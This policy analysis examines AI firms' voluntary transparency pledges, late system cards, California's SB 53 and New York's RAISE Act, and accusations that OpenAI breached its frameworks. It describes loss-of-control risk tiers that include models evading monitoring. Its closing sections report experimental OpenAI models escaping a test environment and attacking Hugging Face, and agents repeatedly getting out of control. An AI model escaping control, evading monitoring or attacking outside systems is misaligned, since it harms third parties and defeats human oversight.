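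Critics mainly objected to the tests themselves. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to finish testing for catastrophic risks in about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The test results were still unpublished, so outsiders had little evidence for judging the dispute.

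OpenAI has a fair defence on timing. Much of the system card covers speech, including the risk that the model imitates a user's voice, and OpenAI only began offering the new voice mode to a small group of subscribers on July 30. But the text and image features had been public since May. OpenAI could also have argued that the July scope clause didn't cover GPT-4o, since the company said the model only matched its predecessor on English text and code. That argument depends on what "overall more powerful" means, because GPT-4o was better at other languages, images and sound.

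### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a six-page model card 22 days later, on April 16. Google had called the model its most intelligent, so the scope clause is a weak defence here. Before the card was published, Fortune reported that Google appeared to have broken promises it made to the US government and at international summits.

Google replied that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. The model became generally available in June, so by that standard the card was early. But the promise covers "public releases" and makes no exception for experimental ones. It would mean little if a company could postpone its report by calling a model experimental when anyone could already use it.

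In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking a different pledge. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies had promised to assess their models' risks before deployment and report publicly on capabilities. The critics complained that the first model card came out weeks late and did not mention outside testing. A later update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google said it was keeping its commitments, but confirmed that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute access to the model only after release.

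### Does a late report break the promise?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who found the companies' compliance weak in 2024, did not think lateness alone broke either pledge. The Seoul text asks for public reporting without specifying when, and he argued that the same is true of the White House promise to publish reports "for" new releases. He also thought Google was an odd target, because Meta and xAI published far less about their tests. After others pointed him to the details of the letter, he accepted that Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, though he didn't think they mattered much.

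He is right about the wording, but readers naturally expect a report while it is still useful, and a company that wanted two months could have written "within two months".

Requiring the report on release day could lead staff to rush their tests, or to spend the last week before a launch writing instead of looking for problems. Allowing another month would avoid some of this. If the greatest dangers come from models that a company uses internally before release, the release date isn't a very good deadline.

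Some of Google's critics cared less about the month's delay than about what it suggested about the company's testing. Under Commitment 6, a company should report the results of the adversarial testing it used to judge whether the model was fit to deploy. A company that did this testing has the results on release day and only needs to write them up, which could plausibly take three weeks. A delay of nearly three months is harder to explain, and readers may reasonably wonder how much of the testing was finished when the model came out.

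Morar and Trivedi (2023) anticipated this problem five days after the companies signed. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, published by Tech Policy Press, they called for target dates for public reports, arguing that without such dates little would compel a company to put transparency first while racing to release products. They also wanted the companies to work with civil society groups to define consequences for failing to meet their own standards. The White House never amended its text to add target dates or consequences.

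### The promises since 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. No one formally withdrew the White House commitments, but the new administration had little reason to press companies about promises its predecessor had negotiated.

The new administration also opposed much of the state legislation that might have replaced the promises, though California and New York still passed reporting laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

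### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. The legislature found that the major developers had made a practice of publishing safety policies, but that not all of them reported in a way that was "consistent and sufficient". This finding is close to the magazine's verdict that "More work is needed".

SB 53 settles the argument about timing by requiring a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. A system card counts if it has the required contents. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. This test is much clearer than "overall more powerful", though it would not cover a dangerous model trained with less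 computing power.

Every developer of such a model must give its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping human control.

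The law therefore covers only part of what the companies promised in 2023:

| Promised in commitment 6 | Required by SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | Summaries, for catastrophic risks only, from large developers |
| Serious limitations in performance | No |
| Effects on societal risks such as bias | No |
| Results of adversarial testing | Only where the testing is part of a catastrophic risk assessment |

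A large developer could comply fully with SB 53 without reporting anything about bias or the tasks at which its model fails. Wang and colleagues found that societal risks were already one of the three topics on which companies reported least, and the law gives them no new reason to improve.

The law is stricter about omissions than Commitment 6, which let companies leave things out without telling anyone. Under the law, a developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

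The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company in the large category, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one must publish a report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act uses the same computing threshold as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and puts the heaviest duties on large developers, which must publish and follow a safety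 framework. The transparency report also resembles California's and includes the model's release date, languages and types of output, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, a summary of law firms' analyses.

Before the March amendments, the fines were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The firm's alert on the amended act, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, mentions a cap of $1 million per violation, so repeat offenders may face no more in New York than in California. New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so it may be able to ask for more detail than the act requires.

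The European Union relies more on disclosure to regulators. Under its code of practice for the most capable models, companies send full model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only when that helps manage serious risks. The AI Act separately requires a public summary of training data.

### Have the promises lapsed?

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could argue that this has happened. California's SB 53 is in force, and besides model reports it requires large developers to describe how they assess risks, how they use outside testers and how they secure unreleased model weights. The clause on when the commitments lapse doesn't require the regulations to be federal.

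This argument is probably wrong. SB 53 doesn't cover bias, research into societal risks, or helping people recognise AI-generated images, and its public reporting rules omit two of the four things the companies promised to include in their reports. It also exempts models below the computing threshold. The phrase "substantially the same issues" is loose, but it is hard to read it as allowing gaps this large. If parts of the promise can lapse separately, a company has a better case that the law has replaced its duty to report tests for catastrophic risks.

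A federal law might not change this much. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national framework that would codify state laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This would answer the objection that those laws apply only in certain states, but it would also copy their omissions. SB 53 also yields to any federal law that preempts it. If Congress or a court overrode it without a replacement, the 2023 promise would again be the main commitment to public reporting that many of these companies had made in the United States.

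### The accusation over GPT-5.6 and Astra

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose in May 2026. It describes four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of them, it sets out three tiers of severity. For example, a model in the lowest tier for loss of control deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. A model in the highest tier can evade monitoring so well that its developer can't rule out that it has escaped control.

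*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that law at least three times. The releases in question were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI published system cards for them but did not assign a tier to any of the models. The cards instead used the older Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control.

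OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. The company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

OpenAI can partly defend itself by pointing to its framework. There it says that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and prefers to handle manipulation by monitoring models after release. It does not explicitly promise to include a tier number in each system card. OpenAI can also point to cyber risk results published under another name.

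The accusation is much stronger on loss of control. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. If it did so for Astra, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. If it did not, it seems to have departed from its own framework, which the law also forbids. OpenAI could answer the charge by pointing to a separate document, but its reply to Fortune did not identify one.

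If each release counts as one violation, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for the three. The same system cards probably wouldn't have drawn complaints about missing tiers under commitment 6, because it doesn't bind a company to any particular method.

Companies that write their own binding rules have an incentive to keep them vague, and an earlier dispute suggests how they may respond when held to those rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

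Even a report that follows the rules can be too thin to be much use. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that what companies publish about loss of control is too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She writes that researchers at rival companies read one another's system cards to learn how to monitor their models, but seldom find enough detail. SB 53 requires only summaries, so it is unlikely to fix this.

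The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, graded nine companies in July 2026, but its overall grades combine 37 indicators and don't measure public reporting alone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that five of the nine completed the institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, and none of them had signed the White House commitments. This is weak evidence that signing made companies more open, since the signatories may already have been more willing to answer questions.

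### What the state has done

California has acted against OpenAI, though mainly over a different matter. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A month later, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company at the end of September and sued it on November 16.

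The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The opening paragraphs discuss unsafe testing and misleading assurances and don't mention missing risk tiers. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws. OpenAI, the defendant, responded that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

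Commitment 6, the promise to report publicly, would not have required a report on the models that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released them. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, but large developers send their summaries of its risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.
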